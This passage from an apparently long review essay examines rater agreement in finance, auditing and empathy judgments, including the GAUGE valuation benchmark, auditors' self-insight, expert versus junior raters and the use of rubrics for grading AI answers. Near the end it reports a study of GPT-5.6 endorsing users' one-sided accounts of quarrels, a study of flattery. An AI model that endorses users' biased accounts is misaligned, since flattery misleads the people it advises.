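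The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33, and 92.6% of comparisons scored below 0.70. When the tolerances were four times as wide, a third still scored below 0.70. The age of the models doesn't explain the low scores, because the median was also 0.33 among models built from the same year's data. In 14 comparisons of share prices from these same-year models, none agreed within 10%.

| Quantity | Within standard tolerance | Within triple tolerance | Comparisons |
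|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% | 82 |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% | 43 |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% | 86 |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% | 100 |
| Beta | 27% | 67% | 96 |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% | 30 |
| Share price | 24% | 53% | 34 |
| Cost of capital | 13% | 56% | 122 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement falls as quantities move from things analysts can observe to things they must judge. Analysts can read the risk-free rate off the bond market, whereas the cost of capital combines several estimates. For a company without debt, the usual formula is

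cost of capital = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

where beta measures how strongly the share price moves with the market, and the equity risk premium is the extra return that investors want for holding shares. Suppose two analysts agree on a risk-free rate of 4%. One uses a beta of 1.0 and a premium of 5%, and the other uses 1.2 and 5.5%. Their costs of capital are 9% and 10.6%, a gap close to the median of 1.47 points between real analysts.

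Analysts who disagree about the cost of capital also arrive at different share prices. A cash flow that grows forever at a constant rate is worth next year's cash divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the growth rate. If both analysts assume growth of 2.5%, the first values the company at 15.4 times next year's cash and the second at 12.3 times, which is 20% less. The median difference between real analysts' share price estimates was 25%.

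The pattern is less tidy than the 66% and 13% at its ends suggest, because it depends on how strict each tolerance is. When Lu and colleagues tripled the tolerances, agreement on the cost of capital rose above agreement on both long-run growth and the share price. Tax rates also fit the pattern poorly, since they had less agreement than next year's revenue even though they should be easier to look up. The comparisons do clearly show that a benchmark that used one analyst's figures as its answer key would fail most other professionals. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their test "does not determine which workbook is correct".

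### Scoring against the range of practice

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark, GAUGE, to avoid this problem. An AI agent or a person receives three years of a company's accounts and must produce a full valuation model, a short memo and a list of assumptions with sources. GAUGE scores the result on 56 items. A program checks 29 of them, such as whether cash flows tie to the balance sheet. An AI judge scores 23 qualitative items against written descriptions, and numerical rules determine the scores for the other four. A failed item earns 0 points, a pass 60 and an excellent result 100. Serious structural errors cap the total, so a valuation model whose balance sheet doesn't balance can get no more than 40, even if it passes 96% of the items.

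Lu and colleagues score estimates of a company's cost of capital against a range, which is the overlap of two others. The first is the middle 80% of the values that analysts use for companies in the same industry. The second is the figure in a professional's model of the company, widened by 3.74 percentage points, a gap that only one pair of analysts in ten exceeded. An estimate inside the overlap earns full credit, and one outside it by no more than half its width earns partial credit. If the overlap were 7.5% to 10.5%, an estimate of 10% would earn 100 points, 11.5% would earn 60 and 13% would earn nothing.

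To check that its industry ranges were narrow enough to exclude outlying values, the team tested them on assumptions from companies it had left out of the calibration. The ranges included 80.8% of the professionals' real values, about what one would expect from ranges that cover the middle 80%. When the team shifted those values by twice the typical disagreement between analysts, 66.1% fell outside the ranges, and 85.4% did when the shift was three times the typical disagreement. The ranges therefore exclude most outlying values, but they also exclude about one in five of the professionals' real values.

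GAUGE relies on this idea less than its premise suggests, since only two of the 56 items use such ranges. Another item grades the forecast profit margin against a single professional's model and gives full credit for coming within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of it. Lu and colleagues criticize this practice.

The team also had 55 people do three GAUGE tasks each. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The weakest senior analyst scored 83.8, above the strongest junior's 76.6. Of 24 AI agents tested by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did best with 53.4, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 49.6 and GPT-5.6-sol with 46.5. Only these three beat the average student, and the median agent scored about 38. All 24 passed more of the mechanical items than of the judgment items, with a median gap of 26 points, compared with 3.6 points for senior analysts.

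However, the human and AI scores may not be comparable. Juniors passed about 86% of the mechanical items and 59% of the judgment items, while Claude Fable 5 passed 93% and 78%. Over half of the juniors' finished models triggered a cap, compared with 10% of Claude Fable 5's tasks. Yet the juniors' finished models averaged 69.9, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.4. The juniors' average is also surprisingly high under the scoring rule. Items that a program checks can earn at most 60 points each, so a simple average could hardly exceed 60 with the juniors' pass rates. GAUGE's item weights could explain part of this, but the order of the three human groups is still more trustworthy than the gap between people and AI.

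### Criteria and general impressions

Professionals who disagree about a company's value can still agree about the quality of a model. An expert can confirm that an analyst has justified a growth rate, even if the expert would have chosen a different one. Lu and colleagues had three experts score 460 cases on the qualitative items, which include whether a revenue forecast follows real economic drivers. Each item has a written description for scores of 0, 1 and 2. The experts agreed 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, far higher than the median of 0.33 between models in the same field.

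Benchek and colleagues found almost the same level of agreement in accounting, where three experts checked AI answers against yes/no criteria with a kappa of 0.857. The team's rules for writing criteria help to explain this, because they remove many of the reasons two careful people might mark the same answer differently. Each criterion must cover one fact or judgment, make sense on its own, require only what the task requested, and concern the final answer rather than the steps toward it. If rounding could produce different figures, the criterion gives an acceptable range.

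Even so, agreement is less complete for whole answers than for single criteria. The three experts were unanimous on 89.2% of criteria, and each answer had about 14 criteria, so they split on one or two in a typical answer. If the splits were scattered at random, the experts would be unanimous on every criterion for only about one answer in five. These splits make little difference to an average score, but they could matter to a developer who counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

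Raters can show almost no agreement when they score answers on general qualities. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) collected 1,050 answers by asking five AI models ten questions about each of 21 annual reports from large technology companies. Five annotators, whom Mohsin describes as experts, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated separately for each model and quality, ranged from −0.071 to 0.125. The intraclass correlations were also close to zero.

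The annotators may have scored even more broadly than one answer at a time, giving a single score to a model's whole set of ten answers for each report. Mohsin states that they scored every answer, but 122 of the 125 published averages match a whole number divided by 21, as they would if each annotator had given one score per report. If each annotator gave only 21 scores per model, the alphas are also much less precise than 1,050 answers would suggest.

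The annotators did agree on some differences between models. All five gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest, although one had DeepSeek tied with GPT-4. Alpha didn't reflect this agreement because Mohsin calculated it within each model. The diabetes clinicians also agreed more about which group of answers was better than about which answer was better within a group.

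Yes/no criteria explain at most part of the gap between 0.857 and zero, because the tasks also differed. Benchek and colleagues designed tasks with one defensible answer, and the experts found about half the criteria met, which is ideal for kappa. Mohsin's questions were open to interpretation, such as how forward-looking a company's description of its business is, and most average scores were close to 4. Experts can also disagree about yes/no criteria, as two physicians in HealthBench did on about 22% of them. The high agreement on GAUGE's qualitative items is better evidence for written criteria, because those items call for judgment. But Lu and colleagues didn't have the same experts give overall scores for comparison.

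### When experts agree on a criterion but not on its merits

Experts can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion while disagreeing about whether the criterion is right. Suppose a rubric requires a cost of capital between 8% and 9%, and an AI uses 9.4%. Three analysts would all mark the criterion as unmet, even if two of them would have used 9.4% themselves. Their agreement would be perfect, but it wouldn't measure whether they accept the range, because the rubric's author had already chosen it for them.

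A good rubric can produce what Einhorn's distinction calls agreement in fact, without agreement in principle. Experts can give the same ratings because they all read the criteria correctly, even if they share no other principle for judging the work. A rubric can also hide disagreement by omitting a criterion. If it doesn't ask raters to judge whether a forecast is believable, their ratings won't show any disagreement about that, even if the experts would disagree when asked.

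A developer can test for this by having other experts answer the same task without seeing the rubric. Benchek and colleagues included such independent solutions in their quality control. The peer grading by Lu and colleagues is a similar test for valuation, and the experts' answers differed widely. A developer can reasonably trust precise criteria for a bank reconciliation, because it either balances or doesn't. For a share price, it would be safer to score the reasoning and accept a range of figures.

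### Comparing the results

The table below lists agreement by task, but its numbers are not all on the same scale. Correlations are not affected by differences in how lenient raters are, and kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement. The share of figures within tolerance is affected by leniency and is not corrected for chance.

| Task | Study | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tests from one overall rating of controls | Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi | Consensus | 0.94 |
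| Plan tests from ratings of separate components | Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi | Consensus | 0.58 |
| Rate payroll controls from six yes/no facts | Ashton | Correlation | 0.70 |
| Decide reliance on accounts payable controls | Libby, Artman and Willingham | Correlation | 0.68 |
| Rate audit risk for one objective | Buckless | Correlation | 0.63 |
| Rate audit risk for a whole account | Buckless | Correlation | 0.49 |
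| Rate audit risk for a whole payroll account | Strawser | Consensus | 0.45 |
| Plan audit work | Gaumnitz and colleagues | Consensus | 0.62 |
| Plan hours for five audit procedures | Joyce | Correlation | 0.37 |
| Build a valuation model | Lu and colleagues | Median share of figures within tolerance | 0.33 |
| Score valuation models on written 0–2 scales | Lu and colleagues | Kappa | 0.85 |
| Check accounting answers against yes/no criteria | Benchek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.86 |
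| Score general quality from 1 to 5 | Mohsin | Alpha | −0.07 to 0.13 |

For example, the difference in agreement between a correlation of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.86 is larger than it looks. Suppose Ashton's auditors had passed or failed each payroll system instead of rating it, and each had passed half. If their underlying ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 would become 75% agreement and a kappa of only 0.49. Conversely, a kappa of 0.86 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.97.

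## Do experts know what drives their own ratings?

The experts who checked accounting answers against a yes/no rubric nearly always agreed, but a rubric only records what its author believes makes an answer good. If the author's own ratings depend on other things, graders can apply the rubric perfectly and still reward answers the author would mark down.

Haron quotes Ashton's argument that auditors who poorly understand how they form their judgments will be ineffective at teaching the skill to trainees. A developer who trains an AI on an expert's rubric also depends on the expert understanding how they form their judgments.

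### Comparing stated and statistical weights

Ashton tested whether auditors knew what drove their own ratings in his 1974 experiment. After rating 32 payroll systems, each auditor divided 100 points among the six cues according to how important each had been. Ashton then estimated the weight of each cue from the auditor's ratings and rescaled these weights to add up to 100. He measured the auditor's self-insight as the correlation between the weights and the points.

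In this invented example, an auditor rates all 32 combinations of five yes/no cues on a scale from 1 to 6. A cue's effect is again the difference it makes to the average rating.

| Cue | Effect on rating | Statistical weight | Points the auditor gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people prepare and pay the payroll | 3.00 | 60 | 40 |
| A supervisor approves the hours | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| An outsider reconciles the bank account | 1.00 | 20 | 15 |
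| Someone checks names against personnel files | 0.25 | 5 | 15 |
| Managers compare the payroll with the budget | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |

Both sets of weights average 20. Subtracting 20 from each number gives 20, 0, −5, −5 and −10 for the points, and 40, −15, 0, −15 and −10 for the statistical weights. The formula used earlier to correlate two auditors' weights then gives:

r = (800 + 0 + 0 + 75 + 100) / √(550 × 2,150) = 975 / 1,087 = 0.90

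Nearly all of this apparently excellent self-insight comes from the first cue. The correlation over the other four cues is −0.29. Of those four, the auditor gave the most points to approved hours, which hardly affected the ratings. When one cue affects the ratings far more than the rest, anyone who identifies it gets a high self-insight score.

If a developer turned the points into a rubric, a payroll system whose only control is separated duties would score 40, and one with only approved hours, name checks and budget comparisons would score 45. Assuming the auditor gives a 1 to a system with no controls, the auditor's own ratings would be about 4 and 2, so the rubric would reverse the auditor's ranking.

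Such reversals are the exception, though. Across all 32 systems, the rubric's scores correlate at 0.91 with the ratings that the statistical weights predict. The auditor likes all five controls, so a system with more of them tends to do better whatever the exact weights. If the rubric counted every criterion equally, as Benchek and colleagues' accounting rubrics do, the correlation would be 0.69. So stated weights can be useful even when they are partly wrong. Leaving out an important criterion does more damage. A rubric that omitted separated duties would reach only 0.36, even with perfect weights for the other four controls.

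### Auditors' self-insight

Auditors usually scored well on self-insight. *Descriptive Modeling of Auditors' Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton and Brown, 1980) found an average of 0.86 in its replication. Haron reports a range of 0.34 to 0.89 in earlier studies.

The high figures are less impressive than they look, because the cues about separation of duties dominated the ratings. An auditor in Ashton's first experiment might remember from a textbook that separation matters, and give the two separation cues 30 points each and the other four 10 each. If the statistical weights are 32, 32, 18, 12, 6 and 0, the auditor's self-insight is 0.89, even though the auditor didn't distinguish among the other four cues. A stricter test would also compare each auditor's points with colleagues' statistical weights. If the points match those weights just as well, the auditor may only be repeating what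 the profession teaches.

Haron found much less self-insight, 0.29 among external auditors and 0.62 among internal auditors. The external auditors gave more points to "administrative" controls, a category that includes separation of duties, than to "accounting" controls. But their ratings depended most on two accounting controls, checking the names on the payroll and checking time cards. The two separation-of-duties cues accounted for only about 30% of what the influential controls explained, so the auditors had no single dominant principle to report.

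However, each auditor rated too few cases for Haron to estimate individual weights, so these figures compare a group's points with the weights from its combined ratings. The correlations are based on only eight controls, so the difference between 0.29 and 0.62 could also easily be chance.

Forensic experts, who investigate fraud, seem to know their own priorities fairly well. Webber, Apostolou and Hassell (2004), in *Management Fraud Risk Factors*, asked experts at four of the "Big 5" accounting firms about the warning signs listed in a US auditing standard, and found "moderately high" self-insight. They compared the weights the experts said they gave each factor with weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare factors two at a time and a calculation converts their answers into weights. Both sets of weights came from opinions about the factors, not from ratings of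 companies. The experts therefore described their priorities in much the same way under two methods, which is weaker evidence of self-insight than a match between their stated priorities and their ratings of actual cases.

It's unclear whether self-insight improves with experience. It fell with experience in Ashton's original study, but Haron reports that it rose in Hamilton and Wright's payroll study of 17 practicing auditors. In *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments* (2009), auditors and company managers judged controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires both groups to evaluate them, and divided 100 points among six cues. The more experienced participants did not have significantly more insight into what they had relied on.

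### Why auditors did better than people in other experiments

Psychologists had generally found less self-insight in other kinds of judgment. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Auditors may do better because their training teaches them which cue matters most. Ashton's design probably helped too, because his cues were few and uncorrelated, and the auditors assigned their points just after rating 32 cases, when they could still remember what had influenced them.

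Part of the contrast may come from how researchers calculate the weights. Ashton used the share of the variation in ratings that each cue explained, which grows with the square of the cue's effect. On that scale, separated duties in the example would have a weight of 87 instead of 60. An auditor who reported the effects exactly would seem to understate the main cue and overstate the minor ones, which is the bias the psychologists described.

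In all of these experiments, the task was also easier than writing a rubric, because the researchers supplied the cues. An expert writing a rubric has to think of the criteria too, and forgetting one can do far more harm than giving it the wrong weight.

### Rubrics for audit workpapers

For *FinancialAuditBench*, a senior auditor with more than ten years' experience wrote example rubrics for the core areas of an audit. An AI model then extended their structure to the remaining tasks. Licensed accountants tested the rubrics on several AI systems' work and revised them. The rubrics average ten checks per workpaper. Without an agreement figure, we can't tell whether another senior auditor would have chosen similar checks.

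Trying rubrics on real answers is a sensible precaution, because an accountant who sees good work fail can tell that a criterion is too strict. Missing criteria are harder to notice. When auditors reviewed the AI systems' completed workpapers, they found that the systems explained at length how they had reached an answer but often left the conclusion unclear. The systems also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells poorly, which made the work harder to review. Clear documentation is a core part of audit quality, but the rubrics cover only data points, calculations and conclusions. The developers recommend that future tests also assess clarity. They may have left it out because it is hard to grade, but training on these rubrics would not reward a system for writing more clearly.

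The pass mark also relies on the strong assumption that auditors would reject a workpaper for any single failure. A workpaper passes only if it meets every applicable criterion, so no criterion can outweigh another. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of criteria on average, but only 69.17% of its workpapers passed. If auditors would overlook some of the failures, that pass rate is too low.

A direct test is to ask the same experts for both criterion scores and an overall verdict. Haron did something close to this by having the same auditors rate both individual controls and the whole system against five audit objectives. In both groups of auditors, the average rating of the individual controls differed significantly from the rating of the whole system, although the two were correlated for four of the five objectives. Haron concludes that the auditors didn't seem to base their overall ratings on their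 ratings of the individual controls.

The auditors may have been consistent. One control can catch what another misses, so a system may be stronger than the average of its controls. A rubric that averages its criteria would not capture this, even if the expert chose every criterion correctly.

### Stated criteria that made predictions worse

If experts' stated criteria describe their ratings well, those criteria should help a model predict the ratings. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. A questionnaire then asked about their background, how they scored each quality, and their reasons for the scores they would give to certain example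 proposals.

The researchers put this information into a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by making targeted changes to the model, and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as the expert. With only the expert's background, the model matched 29% of scores, averaged over the nine experts. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this to 26%, and also adding the explanations of examples lowered it to 24%. The criteria made predictions worse for seven experts and better for one.

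Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, meaning that experts can't fully put it into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalizing. The editing technique could also explain the drops, since researchers mostly use it to correct facts, and a longer description might make it work less well whatever the description contained. Giving the model a different expert's criteria would have tested whether length was the cause. Several of the drops are also small, probably only one to three scores.

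The experts' standards may also have shifted. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they may come from as few as eight scores. If these changes are typical, an expert could describe their current criteria accurately and still fail to explain the scores they gave three months earlier.

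The model matched between 33% and 36% of scores for technical validity, specificity and market size, but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think the first three are easier because a reader can judge them from the proposal itself. That seems doubtful for market size, which they elsewhere list among the qualities that often require outside knowledge. Random guesses on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time, so the model's scores for innovativeness were probably much too high or too low. That looks more like a difference in leniency than evidence of unspoken criteria.

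### Inferring reasons from ratings

When experts can't state their criteria, a developer can try to recover them from the ratings. Policy capturing does this for cues a researcher chose in advance. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to guess the rater's reasoning. The model takes an item and the rating instructions and generates reasoning and a rating, 16 times. The researchers keep the first attempt whose rating matches the human one and use its reasoning as a substitute for the rater's.

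The researchers use the collected reasoning to write better instructions. A model summarizes ten samples for each rating level into a step-by-step procedure. The researchers also extract short criticisms from 50 samples per level, pick the most typical, and have a model turn them into a fuller description of the level. For example, the original instructions for rating story complexity say that a 2 has few elaborate elements. The new ones add that these elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

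With the new instructions, four AI judges agreed slightly more with human raters. Across eight sets of ratings, including ratings of essays, translations and chatbot answers, the average Kendall's tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that the AI judges ordered as humans did rose from about 66% to about 68%.

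The reasoning made more difference in training. A smaller model's tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281 when the researchers trained it on ratings and inferred reasoning, but was 0.191 when they trained it on ratings alone.

None of this shows that the inferred reasoning resembles the raters' thinking, which nobody recorded. A matching rating is weak evidence because a model picking at random from a five-point scale has a 97% chance of matching at least once in 16 attempts. People can also reach the same rating for different reasons. In Cotoranu (2026), *Beyond Agreement*, two cybersecurity experts rated 71 short explanations using the same rubric, and their written justifications varied even when their ratings matched.

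Zhang and colleagues also showed the model the human rating and asked it to justify that rating. The resulting instructions worked about as well as the main method on one of three tasks and less well on the other two, but they beat the original instructions on all three. So some of the benefit probably comes from clearer instructions, whether or not they reflect the raters' thinking.

Zhang and colleagues suggest showing raters several possible lines of reasoning and letting them choose the one closest to their own. This would take less effort than writing out their reasons. But it still relies on self-insight, and an expert might choose the most respectable reason instead of the real one.

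### When to ask for criteria, ratings or both

Written criteria work best where a profession has already agreed on what matters, such as whether an invoice matches the amount in the ledger, because experts can then report a shared rule without much insight into their own habits. Ratings are better for qualities that experts recognize but might not think to list, such as whether a reviewer can follow a workpaper. Ratings also show how experts trade one quality off against another.

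Most professional work involves both kinds of quality, so a developer should collect criteria and ratings for at least a sample of answers. The experts could rate several AI answers to the same task before they see the rubric, and the developer could compare their ratings with the rubric's scores. If an answer scores well on the rubric but an expert rated it poorly, the expert can look for the missing or misweighted criterion. The developer should test the revised rubric on new answers, because it's easy to invent a criterion that explains ratings after the fact.

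The experts should also rate some answers twice, so that the developer doesn't mistake their inconsistency for a flaw in the rubric. The two sets of ratings from Ashton's auditors correlated at 0.81. If an expert is that consistent and the errors are random, even a rubric that captured the expert's standard perfectly would correlate with either set at only √0.81 = 0.90. A rubric that reaches 0.85 is nearly as good as it can be, while one at 0.50 is probably missing something important.

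Estimating the weight of every criterion is rarely practical. Ashton's auditors rated 32 payroll cases in one sitting, but 32 comparisons would take most of a working week at the pace of the professionals in *GDPval*. Accounting rubrics also have different criteria for each task, so the expert would have to start again for each one. Comparing the rubric's total scores with overall ratings takes far fewer judgments and can still show when a rubric favors the wrong answers.

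## Do experienced professionals rate better than novices?

Checking a rubric against experts' own ratings takes hours of professional time, so a developer will want to know whether students, junior accountants or laypeople could do some of the rating instead. Early auditing studies suggest they could. In *Students as Surrogates in Behavioral Accounting Research*, Ashton and Kramer (1980) had 30 auditing undergraduates judge internal controls in 32 cases and concluded that students could adequately stand in for auditors. Among practicing auditors, Ashton and Brown found no significant link between years of experience and several measures of performance, and Hamilton and Wright's payroll study had similar results.

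In most other tasks, students have been poor substitutes. In *Students as Surrogates for Managers*, Trottier and Gordon (2018) list 22 earlier studies that compared students with managers, auditors, consumers and other groups. They classified students as adequate in four studies and inadequate in 12, and the other six had conditional or inconclusive results. Five of the studies tested knowledge or recall of controls and accounting errors, and students fell short in all five. Ashton and Kramer's students did not have this difficulty because each case listed the relevant facts.

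Novices may rank things correctly even when their scores differ from those of professionals. Trottier and Gordon asked 118 Canadian managers and 103 accounting students how likely a fictional manager was to record a loss on failing equipment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students' average was about half a point lower. But when the loss would be permanent, both groups thought a bonus plan made the manager less likely to record it, by 0.90 points among managers and 0.87 among students. The students would have been good enough for comparing the situations with and without a bonus plan, but not for an absolute score.

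### Managers and juniors on two tasks

*Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) argues that the payroll experiments were unlikely to detect an effect of experience. Separation of duties is one of the first things auditors learn, so even first-year auditors know about it. The cases also left out deciding what to look at, the step where Bonner expected experience to help most. In a survey, partners and managers said that internal control tasks required between 1.3 and 2.9 years' experience on average. Bonner therefore considers it reasonable to compare auditors who have less than three years' experience with those who have more, as Hamilton and Wright did, but only if the auditors do the whole task.

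Studies that did find a benefit from experience didn't separate its effect from that of ability. In 1979, Moriarity found that experienced auditors predicted bankruptcies better than students did. The auditors may have known more about bankruptcy, or they may just have been more capable people, since firms tend to promote their best staff.

To separate the effects of knowledge from those of ability, Bonner compared managers with second-year staff on two tasks. The first was to assess control risk, which both groups did at work. The second was to assess the risk that analytical procedures, which are broader checks on the accounts such as comparing sales with last year's, would miss a serious error. The managers had training and experience in the second task, while the second-year staff had little or none. The tasks were otherwise similar.

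A wider gap between managers and juniors on analytical risk than on the other task would suggest that the managers' advantage came from knowledge. If managers were simply brighter or more careful, they should have beaten the juniors by about the same margin on both tasks. Abler people might also do better by a wider margin if analytical risk were just the harder task, even without special knowledge. But managers' ratings agreed with each other about equally well on both tasks, so analytical risk seems to have been hard only for people who hadn't learned it.

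Bonner first tested whether auditors could pick out relevant cues. Twenty-eight managers and 38 juniors from two national firms each saw 16 items for one of the tasks, half of them relevant, and marked the ones they would consider. For control risk, checking that no invoice numbers were missing was relevant, and the seasonality of sales was not. Auditors gained a point for each relevant item they marked and lost one for each irrelevant item, so a perfect score was 8 and marking everything scored 0.

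Across both firms, the managers' advantage was not significantly larger on analytical risk than on control risk (p = 0.54). Bonner's prediction held at only one firm, where managers did better than juniors on analytical risk and about the same on control risk. Even there, the key comparison was barely significant, and the test appears to be one-sided. At the other firm, managers were no better than juniors on either task. Those managers recognized the relevant items but also accepted many irrelevant ones.

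The firms' manuals may explain this. The firm with the better managers had a form for assessing analytical risk and detailed instructions on which facts mattered, while the other had no form and less guidance. Being told what was relevant may therefore have helped more than years on the job, although with only two firms, something else could account for the difference.

Bonner then removed the need to choose cues. Another 23 managers and 41 juniors each rated 16 cases for one of the tasks on a nine-point scale. Every case listed five relevant facts, each marked high or low, much as in Ashton's payroll cases.

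| Task | Raters | Correlation between two raters | Agreement on weights | Fit to own weights | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical risk | Managers | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Analytical risk | Juniors | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 20 |
| Control risk | Managers | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Control risk | Juniors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 6 |

Agreement on weights is the correlation between two auditors' weighted sums of the cues. The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the correlation between raters.

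On analytical risk, two managers would put a random pair of cases in the same order about 72% of the time. Two juniors would do so about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. The juniors disagreed mainly because they used different weights, though each followed their own quite closely. Multiplying agreement on weights by the square of the fit, as with Buckless's auditors, gives 0.20 × 0.87² = 0.15 for the juniors. That would rise to 0.74 × 0.87² = 0.56 with the managers' agreement on weights, but only to 0.20 × 0.93² = 0.17 with the managers' fit.

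Bonner thinks auditors learn these weights by performing the checks in many situations and finding out which facts revealed an error. Juniors often gather the evidence for someone else to interpret, so they may never hear whether there was an error.

The managers' lead in agreement was about twice as large on analytical risk (0.46) as on control risk (0.21), which supports the idea that task knowledge matters. But Bonner's summary that this knowledge helped only with analytical risk seems too strong, because managers also agreed noticeably better on control risk. Either the juniors still had something to learn about control risk or the managers had some general advantage. The significance test has the same flaw as Buckless's, since its 521 pairs of auditors came from only 64 people.

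Based on these figures, a developer would need roughly eight juniors to match the reliability of one manager on analytical risk, and between two and three on control risk. A manager who costs five times as much as a junior would therefore be good value for analytical risk but not for control risk. This calculation favors the juniors, however, because adding more of them brings the average rating closer to what juniors as a group think, which may differ from what managers think.

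Asking candidates what matters may not help a developer find good raters. When Bonner had auditors rank the eight relevant items by importance, managers agreed with each other no more than juniors did on either task. The managers' advantage appeared only when they rated cases. This fits the earlier evidence that people's stated priorities can differ from the weights in their ratings.

### Difficult tasks and specialist knowledge

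In 1987, Abdolmohammadi and Wright compared experienced and inexperienced people on audit tasks with different amounts of structure. A structured task has a clearly defined problem, a few specified answers and little need for judgment. In an unstructured task, the auditor has to do more to define the problem and identify possible answers, and must use more judgment. The researchers used the opinions of 88 partners and managers to determine the staff level at which auditors develop the skills for each task. They counted people at or above that level as experienced, and more junior auditors and students as inexperienced.

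The two groups made significantly different decisions on every task. When the researchers pooled everyone regardless of the level each task required, they found only one isolated effect of experience. Abdolmohammadi and Wright concluded that students and junior auditors are questionable substitutes for professionals in complex decisions. Sayrani, Khajavi and Noshadi, in *An Examination of the Effects of Experience and Task Complexity*, used the same approach in Iran and reached a similar conclusion, especially about unstructured tasks.

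Bonner objects that the 1987 tasks differed in too many ways. The amount of experience that counted as "experienced" varied, and only the less structured tasks required auditors to judge how strongly each cue was present. The decision in the structured task also depended on the decision in the semi-structured one, so an effect in one could carry over to the other. The differences between experienced and inexperienced auditors could come from knowledge, from other personal qualities, or from the tasks themselves. Even where experienced auditors decided differently, their decisions weren't necessarily better.

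Experience may also stop making much difference after a few years. In 1984, Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau had students, audit seniors and partners judge materiality, which is whether an item is large enough to matter to people who read the accounts. The students agreed with each other less than the auditors did and were less consistent in their own judgments. But the seniors did not differ significantly from the partners, who had many more years of experience. For similar work, developers may gain little by hiring partners instead of seniors.

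Relevant specialization can matter more than additional years of experience. In *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* (1987), auditors evaluated the controls in a simple computerized system. Agreement was high among both specialists and non-specialists, but experienced non-specialists agreed with each other less than specialists did. Inexperienced non-specialists also gave less reliable ratings than specialists.

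Only the experienced non-specialists considered separation of duties important. They may have been applying a rule from manual bookkeeping to a system where it mattered less, in which case their experience misled them. Or they may have been right, and the specialists underrated an old risk. Agreement figures can't show which group was right, but a developer should be wary of assuming that a senior generalist can judge specialized work.

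### Lay raters and emotional support

The gap between professionals and laypeople should be wider than the gap between managers and juniors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and AI models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The 21 questions, divided into four sets, included how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

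Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between the experts and the crowd, and 0.60 between the experts and an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's figure doesn't show that it judged better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than any one expert's ratings. They compared the crowd with the same median, and its agreement was still much lower.

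Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They also sometimes reached the opposite judgment. When one supporter replied "Yea, we all wish things were different", experts considered it dismissive, while one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions. At least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

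Neither training crowd workers nor averaging several of their ratings closed the gap with experts. The crowd workers who rated one of the four sets had received an hour of training, but they still fell short of experts, even when judging whether a reply explored the other person's feelings. Laypeople did well on some questions, though. When they judged whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, their agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the median of 0.53 between pairs of experts, so most people can probably recognize warmth without training.

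Laypeople find it harder to recognize that an answer can sound kind while reinforcing a one-sided account of a quarrel. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this in GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They measured three behaviors: soothing, which comforts the user; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the user's view of what happened and who was to blame.

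Two clinically trained raters scored 60 of the answers. Ninety-four American adults scored a set of 90 that included those 60, with about three people rating each answer. Two AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored them.

| Behavior | Two trained raters | Two lay raters | Lay average and trained average | AI judges and trained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
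| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The figures for two lay raters are intraclass correlations, and the others are weighted kappas. Where reliability is 0.08, a developer would need about 46 lay raters per answer to raise it to 0.80, compared with 11 for soothing.

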